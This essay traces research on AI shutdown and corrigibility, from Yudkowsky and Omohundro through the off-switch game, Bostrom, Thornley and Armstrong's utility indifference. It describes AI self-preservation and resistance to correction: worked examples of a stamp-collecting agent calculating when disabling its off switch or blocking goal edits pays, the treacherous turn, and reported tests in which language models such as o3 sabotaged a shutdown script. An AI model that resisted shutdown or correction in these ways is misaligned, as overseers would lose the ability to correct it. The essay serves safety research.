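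Yudkowsky mentions shutdown when discussing an AI that has lost its entire moral philosophy. He hoped that such an AI, with no reason left to prefer one outcome to another, would shut itself down in an orderly way because an earlier injunction had prepared it for that loss. He does not say in this passage whether an AI with intact goals would let someone else shut it down, though his argument about accepting edits suggests that it would if it thought the programmers had good reason.

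### From the programmers to humankind

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) took the final say about Friendliness away from the programmers. The AI was to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together, and to act where those wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is for box B even though his decision is for box A. An AI that serves volitions may therefore have reason not to do what anyone tells it.

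In that essay, Yudkowsky described his original problem in terms very close to those of the 2015 paper. An AI that rewrites itself and always maximizes a fixed utility function will stop people from altering that function, so he had needed a "correctable utility function" that would survive the AI's changes to itself. He added that he hadn't used those words at the time.

Stopping plays a larger role in the 2004 plan. If people's extrapolated wishes are too contradictory or unpredictable, a young AI leaves the question open instead of guessing, and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. If the extrapolation shows that people don't want such a system, it replaces itself with something they do want or shuts down.

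The programmers can also refuse to go ahead. They might appoint a Last Judge, somebody tolerant and broad-minded, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, but couldn't ask for changes. Yudkowsky thought that programmers who adjusted the outcome to suit themselves would be taking over the world, while refusing to go ahead would leave humanity no worse off than before. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", he wrote. If the first design failed, he would allow perhaps three tries in all. Choosing one design out of three gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

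Yudkowsky was not sure that a Last Judge would be necessary, and he saw that the Judge might be wrong, just as somebody from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been horrified by interracial marriage. The veto also expires when somebody eventually makes the last decision. From then on, the AI is irrevocably in motion and the programmers have no special role. Corrigibility has to last for as long as the system runs, whereas the Last Judge inspects the system once, before it starts. The inspection is also useless unless the system gives the Judge an honest forecast, so the Judge depends on something like the earlier rule against concealment.

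In October 2008, Yudkowsky returned to ethical injunctions in a series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, now mainly as advice to people. He argued that evolution has left people prone to find convincing reasons why they should seize power or break a rule for the common good. He concluded that people who know they run on this "corrupted hardware" should keep certain rules even after finding what looks like a good argument for an exception. He had already said much of this in 2001. The title of one post, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", limits the claim to humans because an AI need not inherit their bias. His 2001 case for giving an AI injunctions was based on the chance that the AI was stupid or unfinished.

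Yudkowsky intended injunctions to hold regardless of what the AI currently believes about its goals, though he suspected that an AI that had gone badly wrong would ignore them. The rest of his design relies on the AI being uncertain about its goals in the right way.

### Does uncertainty about its goals make a system defer?

"Corrigibility", a 2015 paper that Yudkowsky co-wrote, denies that uncertainty is enough to make an agent defer to its programmers. In the paper's counterexample, someone tells an agent to maximize human satisfaction, but the agent doesn't know which drug produces the most of it. The agent has good reason to run trials and listen to anyone who knows about drugs, and it may change its mind several times. But when the programmers, who never meant it to drug people, realize what it is going to do and try to stop it, the agent resists. Although it is unsure which drug is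 best, it has no doubt that satisfaction is what counts, and it expects less satisfaction if it stops.

The drug agent resembles the AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 example of a bad design, which proposed to rewire the programmer's brain for satisfaction. External reference semantics was supposed to prevent this problem by making the AI uncertain about what the programmers meant. The counterexample therefore refutes the simpler idea that any uncertainty about goals is enough, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's design. A designer still has to express "what the programmers meant" in a form that a machine can be uncertain about, without inadvertently making permanent the part that they will later want to change.

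Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues made the hopeful case precise in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, and the robot doesn't, but the robot wants U to be high just as she does. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait and let her decide whether to switch it off. Without waiting, the best it can expect is the larger of 0 and E[U], the expected value of U. If it waits and she always decides correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot's expected payoff from waiting is therefore

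E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

So waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose it gives a 60% chance to U = 10 and a 40% chance to U = −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because she lets the good action through and stops the bad one. A robot in this position has a reason to keep its off switch working, even without a separate rule about switches.

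That incentive shrinks as the person becomes more likely to decide wrongly. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once only if e is below 40%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found more generally that the less reliable the person is, the more uncertain the robot has to be before it prefers to wait.

Yudkowsky later objected, in an Arbital article on what he called the problem of fully updated deference, that the uncertainty needn't last. The AI defers because people know something about its true goal that it doesn't, but it does better to learn this by observing them than to defer indefinitely. Once it has learned all it can, it gets no new information from their instructions. In the example above, suppose that observation has made the robot 99% sure that U = 10. Acting at once is now worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 −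 10e, so the robot prefers to act at once if the person errs more than 1% of the time.

A robot that overrules people when it is confident may be harmless if its confidence is well founded, because people are fallible and the robot will usually be right. Yudkowsky had planned in 2001 for a mature AI to outgrow its deference. But such a robot is dangerous if it has learned the wrong goal and is equally sure of it. The programmers then need the off switch, and the off-switch result does not guarantee that the robot will let them use it.

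Ryan Carey's paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed how a programming mistake could remove a system's incentive to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a model of a machine that learns a person's goals while helping to achieve them.) Carey agreed that a system that learns its values has this incentive, provided that the command carries information about which actions are valuable. He then constructed cases in which the incentive disappeared because the programmers had made an error in the set of possible reward functions the system was learning from.

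The robot in the off-switch game can fail in the same way. If its programmers forgot to allow for some harm that the action might do, the robot might think that U is either 2 or 10 when it is really −10. It is still uncertain about U, but neither value would give a competent person a reason to press the switch. The robot therefore gains nothing by waiting for the person's decision, and expects to do worse by waiting if it thinks that she ever makes mistakes. If she reaches for the switch, it can only conclude that she is making one. Likewise, no hypothesis that the drug agent considers would make the programmers' objection correct.

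This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs don't rule out the truth. But programmers want an off switch mainly in case they have made a mistake, and that mistake might be in the robot's initial beliefs. Carey therefore argued for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, the programmers might need to verify only one small module, rather than get all of the robot's initial beliefs and possible goals right.

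## Why goal-directed systems would resist shutdown: Omohundro's basic AI drives

Yudkowsky's 2001 argument was about a single AI whose programmers wanted to delete one of its three goals. In 2007 Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran a small company called Self-Aware Systems, argued more generally that almost any goal, even a harmless one, gives a capable enough machine reasons to keep that goal and to stay switched on.

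Omohundro described four drives in a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 9 September 2007, when he was on the Singularity Institute's advisory board (Omohundro 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). Efficiency is getting more out of the resources a system already has, self-preservation is staying in operation, acquisition is getting more resources, and creativity is finding new subgoals that raise expected utility.

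Omohundro rearranged the list in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper for a conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis. He argued that advanced systems will want to improve themselves, be rational, preserve their utility functions, prevent counterfeit utility (the failure Yudkowsky had discussed as wireheading), protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. In 2007 he had treated the protection of goals as part of self-preservation, but in the 2008 paper he gave it its own section.

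Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his 2007 talk, he had explained that a designer can give a system goals that override a drive, but the system loses something by ignoring the drive.

Omohundro's usual example was a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk in Memphis, he says that people might expect to unplug such a robot if it misbehaved, but that it would try to stop them. He says it would also break into other computers to copy itself, even though nobody had programmed it to do either of these things.

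### How a goal becomes a utility function

Omohundro's argument starts from a system that, like the stamp collector, takes whichever action it expects to serve its goal best. He applied the argument to any sufficiently powerful system, whether built from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

Such a system can change its own program. A better algorithm would help the chess robot in every later game, so it has a strong reason to look for one. But a botched change could leave it pursuing a different goal for the rest of its existence. It therefore has reason to work out exactly what its goals are and write them down before rewriting itself, because goals buried in a complicated program might not survive the rewriting.

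Omohundro expected those goals to take the form of a utility function because he thought anything else would waste resources. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles without ever ending up better off by its own standards. Animals have similar weaknesses. Omohundro remembered a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Evolution removes such a weakness only if the situation comes up often enough to reduce the animal's number of offspring, whereas a self-improving machine can look for its weaknesses before anything exploits them. He concluded that self-improvement would push systems of every design towards maximizing expected utility.

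Omohundro also did not think designers could prevent this by forbidding a system to modify itself. If they lock the code, the lock becomes another obstacle to the system's goal. If they give the system a kind of revulsion at editing its own code, it can build an assistant that runs the improved algorithm, or hire somebody. The prohibition covers only one action, and the system still has a reason to get the same result by other means.

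### Protecting the goal

The argument for utility preservation has the same form as Yudkowsky's argument about the three supergoals. Its premises are that a system's later actions will depend on the utility function it has then, that the system can foresee this, and that it judges possible futures by its current function. The system therefore has a reason to prevent most changes to that function.

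Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters its utility function so that it loves burning them. By the agent's original standards, this is worse than being destroyed, since a destroyed agent only stops collecting books. He expected systems to keep copies of their utility functions in several places, use error-correcting codes against accidental changes, and use encryption to detect deliberate ones. He also expected them to be especially careful while modifying themselves, when a hostile change could be mistaken for an upgrade.

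The argument applies equally to the arsonist and to a programmer correcting a mistake. Both want to replace the system's current utility function, and both replacements score low under that function.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the drive to preserve a utility function. In the first, the function refers to itself. For example, a system might value the total time during which its stored utility function is the constant zero, which it can achieve only by deleting its current function. Afterwards it has no reason to do anything, including change back. In the second, storage is so scarce that the system discards a part of the function it never expects to use. Omohundro thought these two unlikely in practice.

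Omohundro found the third case more interesting and credited it to Carl Shulman. An agent facing an enemy might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and let the enemy see it. Revenge uses up resources, so the enemy would know that an agent without this desire might not carry out its threat. An agent that really wants revenge can deter the attack.

The paper also describes a near-exception, in which a system builds helpers whose utility functions differ from its own. The chess robot might need a lot of sorting done and build a helper whose only goal is to find better sorting algorithms. Designers who want to limit a system through its utility function have to allow for such helpers. Omohundro's example was a rule that each robot may want only one child. Unless the designers are careful, a robot can obey the rule by building one child that has no such limit.

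### Protecting the machine

A similar argument applies to self-protection. A chess-playing robot can't play chess once it is unplugged. If the robot can foresee this and nothing in its goals favours stopping, actions that keep it running score higher than actions that let it be unplugged. Omohundro considered giving the utility function a time limit but thought that this too would need great care, because the system might build helpers that have no time limit.

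In the 2007 talk, Omohundro went further and claimed that an agent gives the lowest possible utility to an outcome in which it dies. That doesn't follow, because if the chess robot counts its wins, it would rather win fifty games and then be unplugged than run forever and lose every game. It does follow that, other things being equal, stopping earlier is worse for the robot than stopping later, and how much worse depends on what it would have done with the extra time.

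Suppose that the stamp collector earns one unit of utility a day for 100 days, and that there is a 50% chance its operators will switch it off at the end of day 10. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is

(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 100) = 55.

The agent can instead spend the first five days disabling the switch. It earns nothing on those days but is then certain to earn on the other 95, so disabling the switch is worth 95. The agent would give up to 45 days' earnings to disable it. Even if the chance of shutdown were only 6%, leaving the switch alone would be worth 94.6, slightly less than disabling it.

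The same calculation applies to an edit of the agent's goal. Suppose that on day 10 the operators may change the goal from stamps to bottle caps. The edited agent might collect 90 units' worth of bottle caps, but the present agent gives these no weight because it counts only stamps. The calculation gives different results for other changes. In each row below, the change has a 50% chance of happening at the end of day 10, and blocking it takes up the first five days.

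| What may happen on day 10 | Leave it alone | Block it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators switch the agent off | 55 | 95 |
| Operators make it collect only bottle caps | 55 | 95 |
| Operators make it divide its time equally between stamps and caps | 77.5 | 95 |
| Operators double the rate at which it collects stamps | 145 | 95 |

The agent welcomes the last change, although it may involve more rewriting than any of the others. Operators could see the agent accept a hundred such upgrades and learn nothing about how it would respond to a change of goal.

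### What Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom added

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky warned against inferring what a machine will do from what it could do. His example was someone who reasons that because a superintelligence could make gigantic cheesecakes, the future will be full of them. This reasoning leaves out why the superintelligence would want to make cheesecakes. Yudkowsky thought that people who feared AI made this mistake as often as people who hoped for great things from it.

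Omohundro argues that a few motives follow from whatever else a machine is trying to do. Yudkowsky reasoned in much the same way about resources when he wrote that an AI does not have to love or hate people to find another use for their atoms.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, asked when a machine with such drives would actually attack people. Having a reason to want more resources doesn't settle the matter, because cooperation may be a better way to get them. Shulman compared the expected utility of cooperating with that of aggression, which may succeed or fail. If success is worth S, failure F and cooperation C, aggression pays only when its probability of success, q, satisfies

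qS + (1 − q)F > C.

The stamp collector's decision about the switch has the same form if disabling it might fail. Suppose operators always switch the agent off on day 10 if they catch it tampering. Success is still worth 95. Failure is worth 5, because the agent wastes its first five days and works only the next five. Leaving the switch alone is worth 55, so the agent tampers only if its chance of success is above about 56%.

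Shulman suggested that even if nobody could be sure of building a safe AI, people might still reduce the danger by changing the other quantities. They could make cooperation more rewarding and commit to this credibly. If the operators promise to switch off a well-behaved agent only 10% of the time, and the agent believes them, leaving the switch alone is worth 91, and tampering is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 96%. People could also build systems whose demands are easy to satisfy. A collector that wants only ten stamps will have them by day 10 whatever the operators decide, so it has no reason to spend five days tampering with the switch.

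This qualifies Omohundro's conclusion, but it also makes the machine's good behaviour depend on how capable it is. An agent that leaves the switch alone because it would probably get caught has less reason to do so as its abilities grow. Bostrom later called the resulting change of behaviour the treacherous turn. The collector that wants only ten stamps is safer in this respect, but only while it is confident that it has them.

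Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated Omohundro's idea with more careful conditions and named its parts. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, an extremely intelligent machine might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a particular beach. The thesis implies that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would not necessarily recognize that its goal was silly and give it up.

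Thorstad quotes the definition of Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence. Bostrom's version of self-preservation explicitly assumes that the agent's final goal extends some way into the future. Such an agent can often do more for its goal if it still exists, so it has some instrumental reason to survive. Bostrom wrote that agents would care about survival to some degree under a fairly wide range of conditions, whereas Omohundro's chess robot will do almost anything to survive.

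Bostrom called the other reason goal-content integrity, an agent's instrumental reason to prevent changes to its present goals. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, he applied this to final goals, not subgoals.

He also thought that goal-content integrity was more fundamental than survival for software, which can copy itself or move to another machine. If the stamp collector has an identical copy ready to take over, its operators can switch it off on day 10 and no fewer stamps will be collected. If they give both copies the bottle-cap goal, stamp collecting ends on day 10. An agent might therefore readily accept shutdown but still resist having its goals edited.

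Bostrom listed four kinds of exception to the tendency of agents to preserve their goals. Two are close to cases in Omohundro's paper. An agent may drop part of its utility function to save storage, or change its goals so that others can trust its promises. An agent may also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. This case is similar to Omohundro's system that values having a utility function of zero, but less perverse.

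The remaining exception is that other people, such as an agent's operators, may have preferences about its goals. Suppose the operators can read the stamp collector's goals and will certainly switch it off on day 10 unless it agrees to divide its time between stamps and bottle caps. If it can't deceive or stop them, refusing is worth 10 and agreeing is worth 55. It accepts the edit because of the threat, as the AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 footnote might have done, but it would still prefer that the operators couldn't read its goals.

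Bostrom didn't much like the word "drive", which suggests an urge that a machine might resist with enough willpower. He pointed out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though most have good instrumental reasons to do it.

### Does every capable system have a goal of this kind?

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the space it searches. The program searches moves and positions. Being unplugged is neither, so the program can't rank it against checkmate.

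The objection is true of ordinary chess programs, and Omohundro invited it by choosing chess. It shows that playing superb chess isn't enough to give a program an incentive to resist shutdown. But Omohundro had in mind a robot that also models the world outside the board, including itself and the person near the plug. The objection doesn't settle what happens when a program plans over events in that world.

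It is less clear whether a system that does plan in the world has to maximize a utility function over lasting outcomes. Almost any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function can refer to the whole history of what the system did. For example, a function could give a high score to histories in which the machine stops whenever somebody asks it to. Omohundro's argument relies on functions that depend on how many of something in the world, such as games or stamps, there are in the end.

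The stamp collector disables the switch only if it also cares enough about later days. If it cares only about its first ten days, leaving the switch alone is worth 10 and disabling it is worth 5. If it discounts the future gradually, the choice depends on the rate. When each day counts for 10% less than the day before, leaving the switch alone is worth about 8.3 and disabling it about 5.9. At 1%, the values are about 36.5 and 58.5, so the agent disables the switch.

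In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so. This supports Omohundro's argument for a large class of agents. It also poses a problem for designers, because the patience that makes an agent useful on long projects gives it more to lose from being shut down.

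Thornley's solution is to give up one of the conditions. Omohundro had said in his Memphis talk that any agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, or others can exploit it. His example of the three cities shows that circular preferences are exploitable. But a system may also lack a preference between two options without regarding them as equally good. Thornley has argued that such a system can avoid exploitation by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down.

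Thornley therefore proposed agents that prefer one course of events to another only when both last the same amount of time. Suppose that tampering still takes up the stamp collector's first five days, but only makes shutdown less likely. If it runs for 10 days, it gets 5 stamps after tampering and 10 otherwise. If it runs for 100 days, it gets 95 after tampering and 100 otherwise. Tampering is worse at either length, and the agent doesn't weigh one length against the other, so under his proposal it leaves the switch alone. Thornley and several colleagues have trained simple agents in small simulated grids to choose in roughly this way. It is unknown whether the same training would work on a system that plans in the real world.

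### How many goals lead to resistance

Omohundro claimed that his drives would appear under almost any goal, but he didn't count the goals that would produce them. Alexander Turner and colleagues did this kind of counting in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (NeurIPS, 2021). A toy case illustrates their method. An agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. It cares only about which state it ends in. Any four different reward values can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest value in 6 of these, and in the other 18 the best policy is to stay on.

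This result does not depend on what the states are. Staying on is optimal for more arrangements of the rewards because it leaves more options open, and the theorem extends this to larger environments with the right symmetries. However, the theorem concerns optimal policies, and the count gives every arrangement equal weight. Engineers don't choose goals at random, and someone who wants a machine to shut down on request will look for an arrangement, among the six, that makes shutting down optimal.

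The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more mixed conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), where he asked which choices instrumental rationality would favour on average if an agent's desires were chosen at random. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, give the agent more choices later, or preserve its desires. He found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation. He thought the biases he did find gave at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligence would be catastrophic.

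Gallow and Turner's group disagree partly about what staying on amounts to. In the toy case, an agent that shuts down loses all its later choices, so a bias towards keeping choices open is also a bias against shutdown. But if an agent can bring about much the same range of outcomes whether or not it survives, as Bostrom's agent with a copy can, the first bias need not lead to the second. Gallow's result agrees with Bostrom's view in at least one respect, that goal preservation has a firmer basis than survival.

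All of these results concern incentives, and an agent with an incentive to do something won't necessarily do it. The agent may not notice the incentive, or may have other goals that outweigh it. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for this, but in his talks he often doesn't. Speaking about the robot and its off switch, he told the Memphis audience, "It will act strongly to try and prevent that."

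*AI prediction case study 5*, by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, assessed Omohundro's thesis as a forecast. They separated the claim that a generic AI design could develop the drives from the claim that it very likely would, and thought he had made a strong case for the first. The first claim is enough to concern designers, because it means they can't assume that a machine with an innocent goal will let them correct it, but it doesn't establish how often real machines will resist.

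Omohundro did not think resistance to shutdown was inevitable. He wanted a science of "utility engineering" to work out the consequences of a utility function before anyone built a machine with it. He compared the danger to stories about genies, as Wiener had compared the danger he described to stories about magic. Omohundro advised choosing the goal very carefully, but he did not offer a method for changing it afterwards.

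### Shutdown tests on language models

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Although the instructions told the models to allow this, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs and its codex-mini model in 12. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, since they also told the models to finish the problems. When the two researchers specified that shutdown took priority, o3, o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped sabotaging the script. Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, with variously worded and more explicit instructions. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that Grok 4 and o3 still interfered the most, and the highest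 rate of sabotage in any condition was 97%. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A model that disables a script to finish its problems is doing roughly what Omohundro described, so DeepMind's explanation doesn't conflict with his argument. But a stable goal of the kind he assumed shouldn't depend so heavily on an instruction's wording or position.

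## Armstrong's utility indifference, 2010

Omohundro's only remedy for resistance to shutdown was to choose an agent's goal carefully. In *Utility indifference*, a five-page technical report for FHI, Armstrong (2010) proposed a way to stop an agent caring about a particular shutdown device without changing its other goals.

Armstrong imagines an AI whose makers aren't sure what motivates it. They want it to cooperate with humanity, but if it is going to turn against them, which he calls defecting, they want to destroy it first. So they rig it with explosives and put someone in a room with a finger on the detonator, ready to press it at the slightest hint of defection.

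An AI that understands this arrangement and could gain by defecting has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard before it does anything suspicious. Armstrong thought this would be only a slight extra difficulty for a superintelligent AI.

When Armstrong presented the idea on LessWrong in 2010, he supposed that the AI's plan had a 1% chance of failing if it ignored the guard, and a 2% chance if it also had to overpower or distract him. An AI that didn't care whether the explosives went off would ignore the guard, because the extra step would make its plan more likely to fail. The guard would then still have a working detonator when the AI defected. The proposal gives people a better chance of responding to defection, but it doesn't make defection less likely.

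Armstrong wanted a method that would work on a utility function too complicated for its designers to interpret, provided that they could access and change it. The direct way to make the AI indifferent would be to give destruction the same utility as successful defection, but the designers would then have to know which outcomes amount to defection and how much utility the AI gets from them. If they knew this, they could simply give defection a very low utility.

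### The correction to the utility function

Armstrong's design puts a chance event, X, such as a quantum measurement, between the detonator and the explosives. If the result is 1, the signal gets through and the explosives go off, and if it is 0, nothing happens. The designers build the device so that 1 is almost certain, then change the AI's utility function so that the AI values the two results equally. They don't change its beliefs, so the AI can know exactly how the device works and how likely the explosives are to go off.

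A "world" here is a complete course of events, including the future. Armstrong puts two worlds in the same group if they have the same history up to the moment of X. Each group E then has two parts: E₁, the worlds in which X = 1, and E₀, the worlds in which X = 0. Let u be the AI's original utility function, and let U(S) be the average utility of the worlds in a set S, weighted by their probabilities:

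U(S) = Σ P(*w*) × u(*w*) / P(S),

where the sum runs over the worlds *w* in S. The new utility function, v, is the same as u in every world where X = 0 and in every world where X never takes place. In a world *w* that belongs to E₁, it is

v(*w*) = u(*w*) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

If the explosives go off, the formula subtracts the average utility of an explosion after that history and adds the average utility of survival after the same history.

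The proof that this produces indifference is short. The correction −U(E₁) + U(E₀) is the same number for every world in E₁, so it moves their average by exactly that amount. If V stands for averages of the new function,

V(E₁) = U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀) = V(E₀).

If p is the probability that X = 1, then before the event the whole group is worth

p × V(E₁) + (1 − p) × V(E₀) = U(E₀).

The probability p has dropped out, so the AI gains nothing by raising or lowering it.

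This equality must also hold as the AI learns more, and it does, because the worlds in a group share a past. Anything the AI observes before X either fits every world in the group or rules them all out, so no observation can rule out E₁ but not E₀.

Armstrong's first version did not have these groups. It added a single correction to every world with X = 1, so that their average matched that of the worlds with X = 0. Bostrom noticed that new information could make the averages unequal again. Suppose there are two possible histories, each with one world where X = 0 and one where X = 1, and all four worlds are equally likely. In the first history, the world with X = 0 is worth 2 and the world with X = 1 is worth 0. In the second, both are worth 0. The averages are 1 for X = 0 and 0 for X = 1, so the correction adds 1 to each world with X = 1. If the AI then learns that it is in the first history,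 the world where the explosives fail is worth 2 and the world where they go off is worth 1, so it again has a reason to make them fail. Grouping the worlds by history adds 2 to the world with X = 1 in the first history and nothing in the second, so the AI is indifferent in either history.

To see the effect on the AI's choices, suppose the guard is going to press the detonator. The AI's utility is 0 if it is destroyed and 10 if it survives. The signal gets through with probability 0.99, and disabling the device beforehand reduces the AI's utility by 1.

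| | Leave the device alone | Disable the device |
|---|---|---|
| Original utility function | (0.99 × 0) + (0.01 × 10) = 0.1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Modified utility function | (0.99 × 10) + (0.01 × 10) = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The original agent disables the device, while the modified agent leaves it alone. The correction doesn't change the right-hand column, because an agent with a disabled device survives whatever the result of X. If the signal got through only half the time, leaving the device alone would be worth 5 to the original agent but still 10 to the modified one.

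### Acting as if the explosion could not happen

The modified agent knows that the explosives will almost certainly destroy it, but it makes the same choices as an agent that is certain to survive. This follows from the formula because U(E₀) is the value each history would have if X were certain to be 0.

A drawback is that the agent doesn't prepare for its own destruction. Suppose it must choose between two plans before the guard presses the detonator. Plan A is a job that is worth 10 if the agent survives to finish it and nothing otherwise. Under plan B, the agent first spends time preparing the work so that others could take over, which makes B worth 9 if it survives and 8 if it doesn't. The original agent calculates that A is worth 0.1 and B is worth (0.01 × 9) + (0.99 × 8) = 8.01, and picks B. The modified agent compares only what the plans are worth if it survives, 10 and 9, and picks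 A, which has a 99% chance of being worth nothing by the original standard.

One LessWrong reader called this an untidy shutdown, and pointed out that such an AI might start flying aircraft or running a nuclear plant even when it knew people were about to blow it up. Another concluded that nobody could let it control an unstable reactor, because pressing the button would then be too dangerous.

The designers can't avoid this by making the correction in the opposite direction. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, which restates the idea, Armstrong (2015) pointed out that if the designers gave survival the same value as shutdown, the agent would act as if shutdown always worked. In the example above, this agent would value plan A at 0 and plan B at 8, so it would tidy up before the explosion. But it would value leaving the device alone at 0 and disabling it at 9, so it would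 have an even stronger incentive than the original agent to disable it.

A simpler method produces much the same behaviour if the agent cannot influence the event. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), a later paper that Armstrong co-wrote, compares two agents betting on a coin. One is convinced that the coin will land tails. The other knows that the coin is fair but gets a fixed reward if it lands heads, whatever else happens. Both will bet on tails at any odds, the second because losing the bet would not change its reward. The paper proves that this holds generally for "unriggable" events, meaning those whose probability the agent cannot affect.

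In the detonator example, the designers could instead give the AI a utility of 0 in every world where X = 1, even those where it has disabled the device and survived. They would then not need to group worlds by their history. The AI would still leave the device alone, because its expected utility would be 0.01 × 10 for leaving it and 0.01 × 9 for disabling it. But if the AI found a way to force X to be 0, it could raise its expected utility from 0.1 to 10, whereas it would gain nothing by doing this under Armstrong's 2010 formula.

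An agent that ignores the explosives can't be deterred by them. In Shulman's calculation, the risk of shutdown gave an agent a reason not to tamper with the switch or attack anyone. Armstrong's correction removes that reason along with the reason to disable the device, so the AI may defect sooner than it otherwise would. One suggestion on LessWrong was to install a second, separate batch of explosives to which the AI was not indifferent. The second batch could still deter the AI, which might try to disarm it but would ignore the first.

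### What the method requires

Armstrong preferred X to be a quantum measurement, or failing that a coin toss in a chaotic environment, so that the AI couldn't work out the result in advance. If X depended on a number the designers had written down the day before, it would be uncertain only until the AI found the number. Once the AI knew that X would be 1, U(E₀) would be an average over worlds with a total probability of zero. To calculate it, the AI would have to divide zero by zero, which might cause unforeseen errors.

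The same difficulty is why the designers leave a small chance that the signal won't get through. If the explosives were certain to go off, there would be no surviving worlds with the same history to average over. In 2015 Armstrong wrote that the designers could set this chance to zero, but warned that doing so might interfere with the AI's calculation of what would have happened otherwise.

Armstrong also showed that the AI doesn't need to tell every history apart from the start. If it can't yet distinguish two groups of histories, it can use one correction for both and refine it later without making its earlier calculations wrong. The proof assumes that the signal is equally likely to get through after either group of histories, which is another reason to use a physically random event. The result also gives the makers a rough check if they have a cruder version of the AI's utility function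 that they can understand. They can see whether this version assigns equal value to the two results of X within each broad category they can distinguish.

Someone still has to sort the possible worlds into groups, and Armstrong thought people were unlikely to manage it. The AI would be much better at it, but he considered it potentially dangerous to delegate this to an AI that was improving itself and revising its picture of the world. His 2015 paper also describes a version without groups. It specifies each world by a list of physical variables, including the result of X, and gives each world where the signal gets through the same utility as the world that differs only in that result. This works if the variables are independent causes from which everything else follows. If the list also includes effects, such as whether the AI blew up, the matching world is one in which the signal failed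 and the AI blew up anyway, so the AI will still prefer to survive.

Armstrong called the correction a filter, F, so that v = F(u). Applying the filter a second time changes nothing, since the two results of X already have equal value. He expected that if a self-improving AI with a filtered utility function later replaced that function, it would choose another filtered one, because it would have no reason to start caring about X. If the filter was a separate and easily checked piece of code, the AI would also have difficulty removing it without its makers noticing.

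But Armstrong did not think a self-improving AI was guaranteed to stay indifferent. Another agent might vow to destroy any AI that had the filter, which would give the AI a good reason to remove it. The AI might also keep the filter but raise the value it places on defecting in worlds where X never happens. The filter does not change the utility of those worlds, so the new utility function would pass the check while defeating the filter's purpose. Armstrong concluded that keeping such an AI indifferent would take great care.

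An indifferent AI may also do worse than neglect its shutdown equipment, the weakness that Carey and Everitt noted. Armstrong's 2015 paper warns that it may dismantle the button if it needs the raw materials. In the example above, if the parts of the device were worth 2 to the AI, taking it apart would be worth 10 − 1 + 2 = 11, compared with 10 for leaving it alone. Armstrong therefore said that designers must combine indifference with more active measures. (The same paper adapts the idea to make an agent indifferent to changes in its values.)

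### The debate on LessWrong

Several readers questioned whether anyone could use the filter. One wrote that if you know the AI's utility function, you don't need to filter it, and if you don't know it, you can't. Armstrong replied that you can know the function without knowing whether you will like its results. A programmer could have the whole function in a file and still be unable to say what sort of future it would favour, and the filter is much simpler than working that out.

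This answers the first half of the objection better than the second. Another reader argued that an AI's preferences would probably emerge from a huge number of inputs and internal calculations rather than be in a separate piece of code. Armstrong said that something, perhaps a simple subroutine or the AI itself while designing its next version, would have to know enough about the function to apply the filter. He didn't explain how to find the function in a system that doesn't store it in one place.

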